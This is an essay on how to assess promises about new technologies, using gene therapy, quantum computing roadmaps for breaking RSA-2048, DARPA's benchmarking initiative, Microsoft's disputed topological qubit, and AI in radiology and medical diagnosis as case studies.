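Many managers judge new technologies by the hype cycle rather than by counting how often past promises came true. The analyst firm Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995 as a curve of expectations over time, with five phases. In the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. Early success stories then raise expectations to the "peak of inflated expectations", and disappointment lowers them into the "trough of disillusionment". After that, they rise gradually along the "slope of enlightenment" to the "plateau of productivity",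 where people use the technology routinely. Gartner tells customers that technologies often take three to five years to pass through the cycle, "but some fall off along the way".

It isn't entirely clear what the hype cycle curve measures. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, note that its users put either expectations or visibility on the vertical axis. Researchers who have looked for hype cycles have mostly counted patents, news coverage or online searches. These counts can fall because people are disappointed or because the technology has become too ordinary to write about.

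Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, tested the curve against Gartner's own technology databases and found a poor match. They thought the idea of a peak followed by disappointment was worth keeping, but not necessarily the model itself. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that the patterns "vary a lot" and that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, a field might keep its funding if people lose faith in one product but still believe in the broader goal.

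The three technologies have also had different outcomes. Internet telephony is now an ordinary way to make a call. High-temperature superconductors have specialised uses, such as in powerful magnets, but have not transformed the electricity grid.

The Economist's *Free exchange* column followed technologies through Gartner's past hype cycle charts and made a rough estimate that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through disillusionment to wide adoption. Many others spread without these swings. Of those that reached the disillusionment stage, six in ten did not recover.

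The curve therefore predicts very little about a single technology. It doesn't show when the technology will recover, or whether it will. In *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, the Gartner analyst Fenn reported that internet telephony, after a long time in the trough, was moving up "through real-world deployments". She knew this because companies had begun to use it, which anyone could have noticed without the curve. The Economist's figure of four in ten is more useful to an investor, but it is only a base rate.

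### Gene therapy after the disappointment

Gene therapy stayed in the trough much longer than three to five years. American doctors began the first authorised trial in 1990. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in Pennsylvania, and leukaemia cases in France followed.

In 2003 the British health department suggested that gene therapies could be licensed within five to ten years. Taken literally, this was right, since the European Commission licensed Glybera, a gene therapy for a rare inherited disorder of fat metabolism, in 2012. But hardly anyone bought it, and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

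Better products began to arrive that same year, 2017, when American regulators approved Luxturna for a rare inherited form of blindness. In 2019 they approved Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy. Without treatment, the severe form of that disease kills most affected children before they are two. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing the patient's own blood stem cells.

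Gene therapy is now an accepted treatment for some blood cancers and a few other diseases, most of them rare. It remains expensive and sometimes dangerous. Zolgensma went on sale at about $2.1 million per patient, and in 2025 two teenage boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving another gene therapy, Elevidys. Pfizer gave up its haemophilia treatment that year because few patients and doctors wanted it. The feasibility claim has come true for certain diseases, but usability is still a problem, and the early vision of routine repairs for common illnesses is a long way off.

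An assessor would have judged gene therapy differently in each decade. In 2003 it looked like a failure, and in 2013 it had one European product that almost nobody would buy. The 101-paper study had a cutoff of about twenty years, and gene therapy still had no licence in Europe or the United States twenty years after its first trial. However, it had reached human patients early, so the 10-to-12-year rule would not have excluded it.

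### What a low base rate says about one promise

A base rate is only a starting estimate, and good evidence can change it a lot. In 2003, it was true that most medical promises fail, but that alone was not enough to conclude that gene therapy would fail too.

Ioannidis gives figures that show how often a treatment that passes a small trial works. Suppose researchers test 110 treatments, of which 10 work, so the base rate is 9%. Because their trials are small, they detect only one in five of the treatments that work. They also give a favourable result for one in twenty of those that do nothing. On average, 2 of the 10 working treatments and 5 of the 100 useless ones will pass. A treatment that passes therefore has a 2 in 7 chance of working, or about 29%. That is about three times the base rate, but the treatment is still more likely to be useless than to work.

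If the researchers ran larger trials that detected four in five working treatments, 8 good ones and the same 5 useless ones would pass, so a treatment that passed would have a 62% chance of working. The base rate is 9% in both cases, so the difference comes from the quality of the evidence. Both calculations assume honest trials. If researchers hide their failures or try several analyses until one succeeds, more useless treatments will pass, and a favourable result will be weaker evidence that a treatment works.

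Someone who makes a promise in a field with a poor record can fairly ask that it be judged on its own merits, but has to offer something that most of the failed promises lacked. A large, well-run trial might be enough, but a talented team and an enthusiastic investor would not be enough, because many of the failures had those too.

The potential benefit of a technology matters as well as its chance of success. A funder who turned down all 101 findings in the early 1980s would have avoided 96 that did not lead to a licensed treatment, but would also have turned down the one treatment that doctors came to use widely.

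## How can outsiders test whether a technology will work?

A large, well-run trial can show that a treatment works before doctors adopt it. There is no useful quantum computer to test this way yet, but the promise of one depends on a series of steps, and outsiders can check which of them engineers have already taken.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Algorithms can use these combinations to solve some problems far faster. In 1994 Peter Shor published such an algorithm for factoring large numbers. A machine that could run it on a 2,048-bit number would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption that is secure only as long as nobody can factor a particular number of that size. Companies also hope to simulate molecules and materials with quantum computers.

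### Why the number of qubits is a poor guide

Physical qubits, the devices on a chip or in a trap, make errors. A common assumption is one error per thousand operations, but factoring an RSA number takes billions. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and repeatedly check them to correct errors. The protection depends on the code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit unnoticed. As *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) explains, increasing the distance reduces the logical error rate exponentially, while the number of physical qubits grows with the square of the distance.

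In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025), working at Google, designed a factoring machine on paper. It needs about 1,400 logical qubits, each failing no more than once in a million billion rounds of error checking. An active logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits at code distance 25, and an idle one in denser storage takes 430. Including the region that prepares special states for the hardest operations, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounded up to a million to leave slack.

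Google's Willow chip demonstrated the principle in December 2024. *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (Ivezic, 2026), a survey of expert opinion by the founder of a quantum consultancy, reports that each step up in code distance roughly halved the logical error rate. Suppose a chip at distance 7 makes one logical error per thousand rounds, about Willow's level, and each further step adds two to the distance and halves the errors. Reaching Gidney's target would take about 40 more steps and, by his formula, about 15,500 physical qubits for each logical one. A company with a million of these qubits would get fewer well-protected logical qubits than a competitor with 100,000 of the better qubits Gidney assumes.

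### Taking a roadmap apart

A company that promises a useful quantum computer by a certain year is making claims about the machine's error rate, number of logical qubits, running time and cost, and about an application that would justify the cost. The promise fails if any of these claims is wrong. At least for factoring, the algorithm is no longer in doubt. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof that the algorithm recovers the factors of an RSA-2048 key if the machine runs it correctly.

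Engineers have demonstrated that quantum error correction works, but they have only extrapolated to the error rates that factoring needs. Nobody can measure those rates directly, even on one logical qubit, because a million billion rounds at a microsecond each would take about 32 years. Engineers have to infer the rate from smaller codes and assume that no type of error too rare to show up in a short test becomes the main source of errors later.

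Several groups have demonstrated logical qubits. Quantinuum reported dozens on its Helios machine, using about two physical qubits for each, and Harvard and the company QuEra ran 48. These counts can't be compared directly with Gidney's 1,400, because a "logical qubit" isn't a fixed unit. Helios has unusually accurate physical qubits, but two of them can hardly provide the protection that Gidney gets from 1,352. An outsider should ask how often each logical qubit fails and how many operations the machine completed with it.

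Running time varies even more between machines. Superconducting chips can check for errors about once a microsecond, while typical estimates for trapped ions and neutral atoms assume a millisecond. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) fitted their factoring programs to several hardware models. One program would take 2.7 days on a superconducting machine of the kind Gidney assumed. On one neutral-atom design, the best program that fitted on the machine would take 29 years. A company could build every qubit planned for such a design and still have a machine too slow to be useful for breaking codes.

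These estimates include qubits and days but not money. If a hypothetical machine costs $1 billion, lasts five years and takes five days per job, it can do 365 jobs at about $2.7 million each, excluding electricity and staff. A company that publishes a date without the equivalent real figures leaves out information customers need.

### How the target came closer

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million, with the same assumptions about the hardware. He did this mainly by storing idle qubits more densely and by doing the arithmetic and preparing the special quantum states it needs more efficiently.

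This was a real improvement, but part of it came from running fewer qubits for longer. The 2019 machine would have used 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for eight hours). Gidney's later design, before rounding, needs just under 900,000 qubits for about five days, or 107 million qubit-hours. The number of qubits fell by about 95%, while qubit-hours fell by about a third.

Estimates fell further in 2026, mostly because they assumed different machines. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) relies on codes that pack logical qubits more densely but require far more connections between physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting circuits whose qubits should very rarely flip between 0 and 1, and its main estimate assumes they never do. Sharma and Lau assumed the same machine as Gidney but shortened the program.

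| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links to nearest neighbours, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | As in 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% errors, up to ten links per qubit |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with no bit-flips |
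| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | As in 2019 |

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against comparing estimates that assume different hardware, so the almost thousandfold drop in the second column over seven years does not mean that the target moved that much closer. It notes that Pinnacle's codes still lack extensive simulations and efficient ways to decode errors, and that a smaller machine with such demanding connections may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The cat-qubit figure roughly doubles, to 45,000, under less favourable assumptions.

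Headlines can also make a task look easier than it is. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 encryption would take between 67,000 and 102,000 qubits, depending on how much the machine does in parallel. The 10,000 figure in the title does not refer to RSA-2048.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Judging by these papers, he was right for at least a year and a half. But programs are still improving quickly, now with AI's help. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a search guided by a language model to cut the number of the most resource-intensive operations from Gidney's 6.5 billion to under a billion.

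Published estimates also tend to fall because researchers have little reason to publish a worse design than the last one. A promoter can then compare the lowest estimate with the company's own qubit count, even if the company's machine meets none of the assumptions behind that estimate. An outsider can check whether it meets them without knowing much physics, since the papers list the assumed error rate, cycle time and connections.

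How much confidence someone needs depends on what they have to decide. Gidney recommended phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and banning it after 2035. He did not expect a quantum computer large enough to break it by 2030, but wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." A bank can reasonably replace its encryption even if the risk is small, but an investor would want much better odds before buying shares in a company trying to build such a computer.

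### An agency that tests promises

Most outsiders cannot inspect a company's hardware, but the US military's research agency, DARPA, can ask to. It began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anybody can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines such a machine as one whose "computational value exceeds its cost".

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), the call for new applicants, describes the initiative's three stages and what companies must submit. In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes its whole design, component by component, and government reviewers judge both the design and whether the data behind it are sufficient. In Stage B, which takes about a year, the reviewers examine the research plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would show the company had reduced those risks. In Stage C,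 which should last about three years, they test components and major prototypes. The maximum award rises from $1 million in Stage A to $15 million in Stage B and $300 million in Stage C.

Applicants must leave out marketing materials, and those invited to make a full proposal present for an hour and then answer questions for two. This process resembles the laboratory visits and comparison of experts that Lucivero and colleagues recommended, but it has far more money and access.

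In April 2025, DARPA chose nearly 20 companies for Stage A, and 11 of them had reached Stage B by November (DARPA, 2025). Four of those 11 (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ) advanced to Stage C in October 2026, while the other seven were still in Stage B. The four joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which DARPA says had reached an equivalent phase through an earlier pilot programme. Google had joined late and was in Stage A despite having built the Willow chip, so the stages do not rank the companies' hardware.

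DARPA thinks it "more likely than not" that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because different companies face different obstacles. Any one company's chance could be much lower. If the six in Stage C each had an independent 11% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be just over 50%. An investor who applied DARPA's estimate to a particular company could be several times too optimistic.

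The public also learns little from the tests beyond which companies have advanced. DARPA keeps proposals confidential and shares its findings with other parts of the US government. Outsiders can't infer that a company failed when it disappears from DARPA's list, because the agency removes companies while they wait for their next contract.

Companies can advertise their promotion while the tests are still under way. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Atom Computing's statement that the final stage brings up to $300 million. In any year, DARPA will pay at most half of what a company spends on developing the machine. The company therefore has to keep persuading investors, and advertising the promotion is a good way to do that.

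The government isn't entirely impartial either. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports the four promotions along with a conditional commitment to lend $150 million to PsiQuantum, one of the companies in the final stage. A lender has good reason to want accurate tests, but it also has a stake in the borrower's survival.

### Microsoft's disputed qubit

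Microsoft is trying to build qubits that need much less error correction. It wants to store information in Majorana quasiparticles, collective states of electrons that should form at the ends of very cold superconducting wires. The information would be spread out, so local disturbances should rarely damage it. A machine made of these "topological" qubits might therefore need far fewer of them.

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip that it said had eight topological qubits and a design that could grow to a million. The paper published in *Nature* at the same time reported only a way to measure whether a wire holds an even or odd number of electrons. *Nature*'s editors added a note that the results were not evidence of Majorana quasiparticles in the devices. Readers also had reason for caution because a Microsoft-backed group had retracted an earlier *Nature* paper about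 these quasiparticles in 2021.

In June 2026 the physicist Henry Legg, in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, challenged the data behind the parity measurement. Microsoft's interpretation requires an energy gap that keeps stray electrons from disturbing the wire. Legg examined measurements of how well the devices conducted electricity and found signs of many states where the gap should be. He also found coding errors in the procedure for choosing where to measure. When he corrected them, more regions passed Microsoft's test, including larger ones where the team had not tried the parity measurement. Those regions would have been natural places to check the result.

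Microsoft replied that the main error barely changed the results, and that the region it had used still passed. It had used the conductance data only to find a promising place to measure. Its evidence was a regular, two-valued electrical signal that, by its account, would fade in a wire without a gap. Legg objected that this argument uses the disputed result to prove that result's precondition. The inference is legitimate if only a wire with a gap can produce the signal, but the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

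Outside experts are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft's claim to have built a topological qubit, though some are hopeful. The physicist Sergey Frolov said in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026) that the 2025 paper probably needs to be retracted. Ivezic quotes Steven Simon of Oxford, who would not bet his life on Microsoft's interpretation but thinks "it looks pretty good". Ivezic also noticed that nearly all the unqualified claims of a working qubit came from inside the company.

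In its defence, Microsoft cited DARPA, which had reviewed the company's public and proprietary results before advancing it. DARPA's reviewers saw data that Legg did not, so their judgement deserves some weight. But according to Ivezic, they assessed whether the roadmap was credible enough to keep testing, not whether the quasiparticles exist.

Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, reported that Microsoft had already announced a successor, Majorana 2, and brought its target for a practical machine forward to 2029. The supporting paper, *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs–Pb Tetron Device* (2026), describes a device that kept its parity for about 20 seconds. The researchers could also add an electron to change the parity on demand, which makes the measurement easier to check. Critics mostly accept that the devices are improving. But a qubit also has to hold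 and respond to controlled combinations of its two states, and Microsoft has not yet shown convincingly that its devices can do this. A demonstration of that control, repeated by an independent laboratory, would do more to settle the argument than another promotion by DARPA.

Legg could critique Microsoft's work because the company had deposited its data in a public archive. A company that published only a press release would have been harder to challenge, so outsiders should be careful not to count a visible dispute as a worse sign than the absence of one.

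### Measuring how far a promise reaches

Someone without data or access can at least compare what people have done with what they promise to do. *Towards a method for evaluating technological expectations* (Sung and Hopkins, 2006) proposes a systematic way to do this using frame semantics, a theory from linguistics in which a word calls to mind a structured situation. "Treatment", for example, suggests a patient, an illness, a substance and a way to get it into the body. An analyst can compare the past or present parts of an expectation with its future parts. Sung and Hopkins called the difference "conceptual distance".

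They applied the method to two sets of expectations about RNA interference, a natural process by which cells silence particular genes. Uncertainty seemed to increase with conceptual distance. Suppose, for example, that researchers can already silence a gene in cells in a dish. Silencing it in a patient's liver would use the same mechanism but require a way to deliver the substance that silences the gene. Curing most cancers this way would also require new target genes and evidence that silencing them helps.

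Outsiders can make the same comparison for quantum computers. Google has shown error correction on a small scale and promises to do it on a much larger one. Microsoft also has to establish what kind of qubit it has. Its promise therefore goes further beyond what it has shown than Google's does, even if both companies announce the same date.

Sung and Hopkins also concluded that giving outsiders more of the experts' knowledge can increase their uncertainty as well as reduce it. An investor who learns what a roadmap leaves out, for example, may well become less confident. But the method depends on which differences the analyst counts, and two sets of expectations are little evidence for a general rule. Distance also doesn't make success impossible. American regulators approved the first drug based on RNA interference in 2018, and it works in the liver.

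### What would the machine be for?

DARPA's test compares a quantum computer's value with its cost, so it requires an application, and the evidence for applications is thin. In its call for applicants, DARPA describes the transformative impact of quantum computers as "credibly hypothesized—but not proven". For most proposed uses, nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computers. DARPA (2024) published studies of possible applications separately from its work on hardware. It plans further workshops starting before January 2027, and six companies are already in the final stage.

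The US energy department has named eight scientific problems for judging the first error-corrected quantum computers. But Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, points out that the department set no public benchmarks for these problems. Without a required accuracy, time and price, a company could solve an easy version of a problem and declare success.

This also weakens DARPA's argument that companies face different obstacles. The six companies' qubits may fail for unrelated reasons, but all six would have trouble finding customers if ordinary computers became good enough at chemistry.

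Factoring has the clearest benchmark, because anyone can multiply the two factors and check the answer. But people are trying to make this application worthless. If they follow the timetable Gidney endorsed, RSA-2048 will be out of use by 2035, two years after DARPA's target date. A machine that arrived on time could still read old recorded messages, but it would have much less value as a codebreaker because the warnings about it had prompted people to move away from RSA-2048.

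## Why can a technology that works still miss its promise?

Software for reading medical images can work and still miss its promise, as can a quantum codebreaker that arrives too late. The software could match specialists on some images within about a year of a famous prediction that it would, yet hospitals still want more specialists than they can find.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the prediction at a conference in 2016. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) would do better than radiologists within five years. *Is the singularity near* has a fuller quotation, including two remarks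 that later accounts often omit. Hinton said that it might take ten years and that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, says Hinton was an expert on whether software could take over the reading of images, but not on whether hospitals should stop training radiologists. In the terms of Lucivero and colleagues, Hinton made a feasibility claim, that software would read images better than people. His advice also depended on two claims he didn't argue for: a usability claim, that hospitals would use the software instead of radiologists, and a desirability claim, that patients would be no worse off.

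The advice was also much riskier than the prediction. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed the advice from 2017, the US would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists, at a rough guess of 1,100 new trainees a year. If hospitals had ignored Hinton and he had been right, some young doctors would have had to retrain, which is a much easier mistake to correct.

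### What the software can read

Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. On that one task, Hinton's prediction came true about four years early.

Most of a radiologist's reading is harder to automate. As Mousa explained in 2025, a typical model looks for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a lung scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models, and know what to ask each one, to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Models are also less accurate at other hospitals than in their developers' tests. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, puts the drop at up to 20 percentage points, which would take a model from 90% accuracy to 70%.

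The US market had 25 AI radiology products in 2016, and regulators approved 253 more in the last year, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Developers are also moving beyond models that each detect a single finding. In September 2026, *Science* published work on a general-purpose imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba, which a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), called the world's first at expert level. The narrowness of the models is therefore a weaker explanation than it was a year ago for why AI hasn't replaced radiologists.

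### The Swedish screening trial

A good score on stored images does not show that patients benefit. The best evidence about patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reported the final results in January.

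In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. A screening method that misses fewer dangerous cancers should result in fewer interval cancers.

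| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The 12% fall in interval cancers that headlines announced could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and narrowly succeeded. The rise in sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031). The radiologists also detected 29% more cancers with 44% less screen-reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

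These are good results for a more modest promise than Hinton's. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the software mainly decided when a second should look. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the software would have done alone.

### The rest of the job

Hinton's advice makes sense if a radiologist's job is only to look at images and say what is in them. Lucivero and colleagues would call this picture of the job the script of his promise, and a day in a radiology department would have been enough to correct it. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot's summary. They also check whether the scan a colleague has ordered is the right one, change the scanner's settings, supervise examinations, discuss results with the doctors treating the patient, and teach. Gans and his co-authors made a similar list in *Prediction Machines*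 after looking into what radiologists do. They concluded that people would still be needed to choose images, use them during operations and overrule the software, though those people might not be radiologists.

But the other tasks don't fully explain what happened. Suppose a department has 100 radiologists who spend 36% of their time reading images. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, 64 people could do the rest. If it saved 44% of the reading, as in Sweden, the department would need 84. A profession with many tasks should survive such software, but it should also shrink, unless the amount of work grows or hospitals don't use the software.

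Radiology hasn't shrunk. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, though inflation accounts for most of that rise. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, when its radiology department was using over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. These figures show that a hospital can use a lot of AI and still hire radiologists, but not that AI creates jobs for them, since the clinic may have been growing for other reasons.

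Some of the evidence against Hinton's prediction is weaker than it looks. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts the prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images, so hospitals could be short of them even if software read every image.

Many hospitals also use the software little or not at all. Only 48% of American radiologists used any AI in 2025. A developer who retrains a model to improve it must get it approved again. Insurers are reluctant to cover liability for diagnosis without a doctor, because a faulty model could harm patients in every hospital that uses it, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. American health insurers also generally pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, so a hospital that removed the doctor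 would save the salary but could lose the fee.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the obstacles are now mainly of this kind. He has said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. Other health system leaders agree, citing savings and better results in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that replacement would shift the risk to patients. MASAI can't settle this dispute, because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups. Another trial could settle it if software alone read the low-risk mammograms in one group and researchers counted the interval cancers.

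### What Hinton has said since

In May 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

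This forecast is sensible, and MASAI supports it. It differs from the old forecast because radiologists who work with software still have to be trained. If Hinton meant only image analysis in 2016, he had no grounds for telling hospitals to stop training radiologists, who spend most of their time on other work.

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that, on another occasion, he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his five years would put the large-scale replacement of radiologists in about 2031. Anyone judging his prediction then will first have to decide whether he was predicting replacement or collaboration.

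### Who was supposed to benefit?

Hinton's first wife died of ovarian cancer, and the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes him as particularly passionate about using deep learning in health care. He presumably wanted to help patients whose disease a machine would catch in time. Hardly anyone would oppose that aim, but it leaves out people whom the same software could harm.

Screening can lead a woman to be treated for a cancer that would never have made her ill, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. The MASAI figures show why this is hard to rule out. They imply that screening detected about 80 more cancers with AI than without it (roughly 340 versus 260), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Standard screening might have found some of them at the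 next round, in which case AI let those women start treatment earlier, but others might never have caused any harm.

The next screening round should help show whether AI mostly finds cancers earlier or mostly finds harmless ones. If it mostly finds cancers earlier, and both groups are then screened the same way, radiologists should find fewer new cancers in the women who had AI the first time. Sensitivity can't be used to tell the difference, because detecting a harmless cancer counts as a success.

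It is also unclear who would benefit from the time that radiologists save. AJMC's *Change is Coming* reports that Jessie Gommers hopes radiologists will turn to other clinical work and patients will wait less. But Issue Number One found radiologists worried that they would have to review more images in less time. A hospital short of money could well use a 44% saving to do more scans with the same staff, which might help patients on the waiting list but would not relieve overworked radiologists.

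Radiologists may also lose skills they need to supervise the software. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Earlier inventions such as the CT scanner gave radiologists more to look at, whereas AI offers them an interpretation. A trainee who always sees the software's answer first may never learn to reach one without it. A trial like MASAI would be slow to show this effect, because most of the radiologists who read its mammograms had trained before such software was common.

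Patients may want different things from screening. One woman might be glad of a result the same afternoon, whoever or whatever produced it, while another might want a second radiologist to look at her mammogram. A programme that reads low-risk mammograms once instead of twice makes that choice for them, and the cancer figures can't show whether they would have chosen the same.

### When leaving out AI becomes negligent

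The software could also change what patients believe doctors owe them. At present, a radiologist who reads a mammogram without AI has done nothing wrong. But suppose standard screening misses a woman's cancer and she learns that screening detects about 81 in 100 cancers with AI and 74 without it. She might reasonably ask why the hospital didn't use AI. If enough people ask, diagnosis without AI could come to seem negligent.

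A 1932 American case provides a precedent from outside medicine. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings, because they had no working radios. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so liability for not using AI might take longer to arrive in medicine, but about half of American radiologists already use it.

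Such a change would affect how radiologists use the software as well as whether hospitals buy it. A radiologist who wrongly overruled the program would have to justify that decision in court, whereas one who wrongly agreed with it could say that she followed accepted practice. Cautious radiologists would therefore learn to agree with the program, and hospitals would still be paying for a second opinion that was rarely independent.

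Public opinion could also move the other way. If one faulty model misread thousands of scans, people might start to think it negligent to let software read any scan alone. An assessor can't predict which will happen, but a hospital writing its rules on AI can prepare for both by recording what the radiologist concluded before she saw the software's answer.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Imaging software interprets a picture that someone has already decided to take. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that also decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

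The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into exercises. Each began with a little information about a patient, and the doctor or AI could then ask questions and request tests. A separate AI program supplied answers from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), 字母榜's Chinese account of the study, explains that MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the diagnosis the others favour, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the work.

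In one case, a patient had weak legs, kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. The language model GPT-5, working without the panel, focused on nerve disease and vaguely attributed the symptoms to several factors. MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums to stomach surgery and a lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference works. It scored 80% on the emergency cases, and the physicians scored 47%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

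The size of the system's lead depends on what the doctors were allowed to do. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) gave the new figure as more than twice as often. The system's score had hardly changed, going from up to 85% to 83%. Physicians without reference works scored 22% in the new study, which would give a ratio close to the old one. Much of the original lead apparently came from comparing the system with doctors who couldn't look anything up.

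Even the smaller lead strongly supports the claim that the system can feasibly find a diagnosis when somebody has already recorded the relevant facts. The study provides little evidence about usability, because real patients forget things and describe symptoms badly. Microsoft also compared its system with physicians working alone, whereas a doctor with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

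There is even less evidence for the desirability claim. King and Nori cited the rising cost of health care when they introduced their result. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems, but no hospital has yet made those savings. The published cases all involved seriously ill people, so they don't show how often the system would order needless tests for healthy people. MASAI's main results are less dramatic, but they come from women in a working screening programme.

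### Should researchers have to defend claims of benefit?

When *Science* published an evaluation of a language model's medical reasoning earlier in 2026, the press release announced that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, praised the paper but called that sentence too optimistic in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model had suggested possible diagnoses as a second opinion and had not managed any patients.

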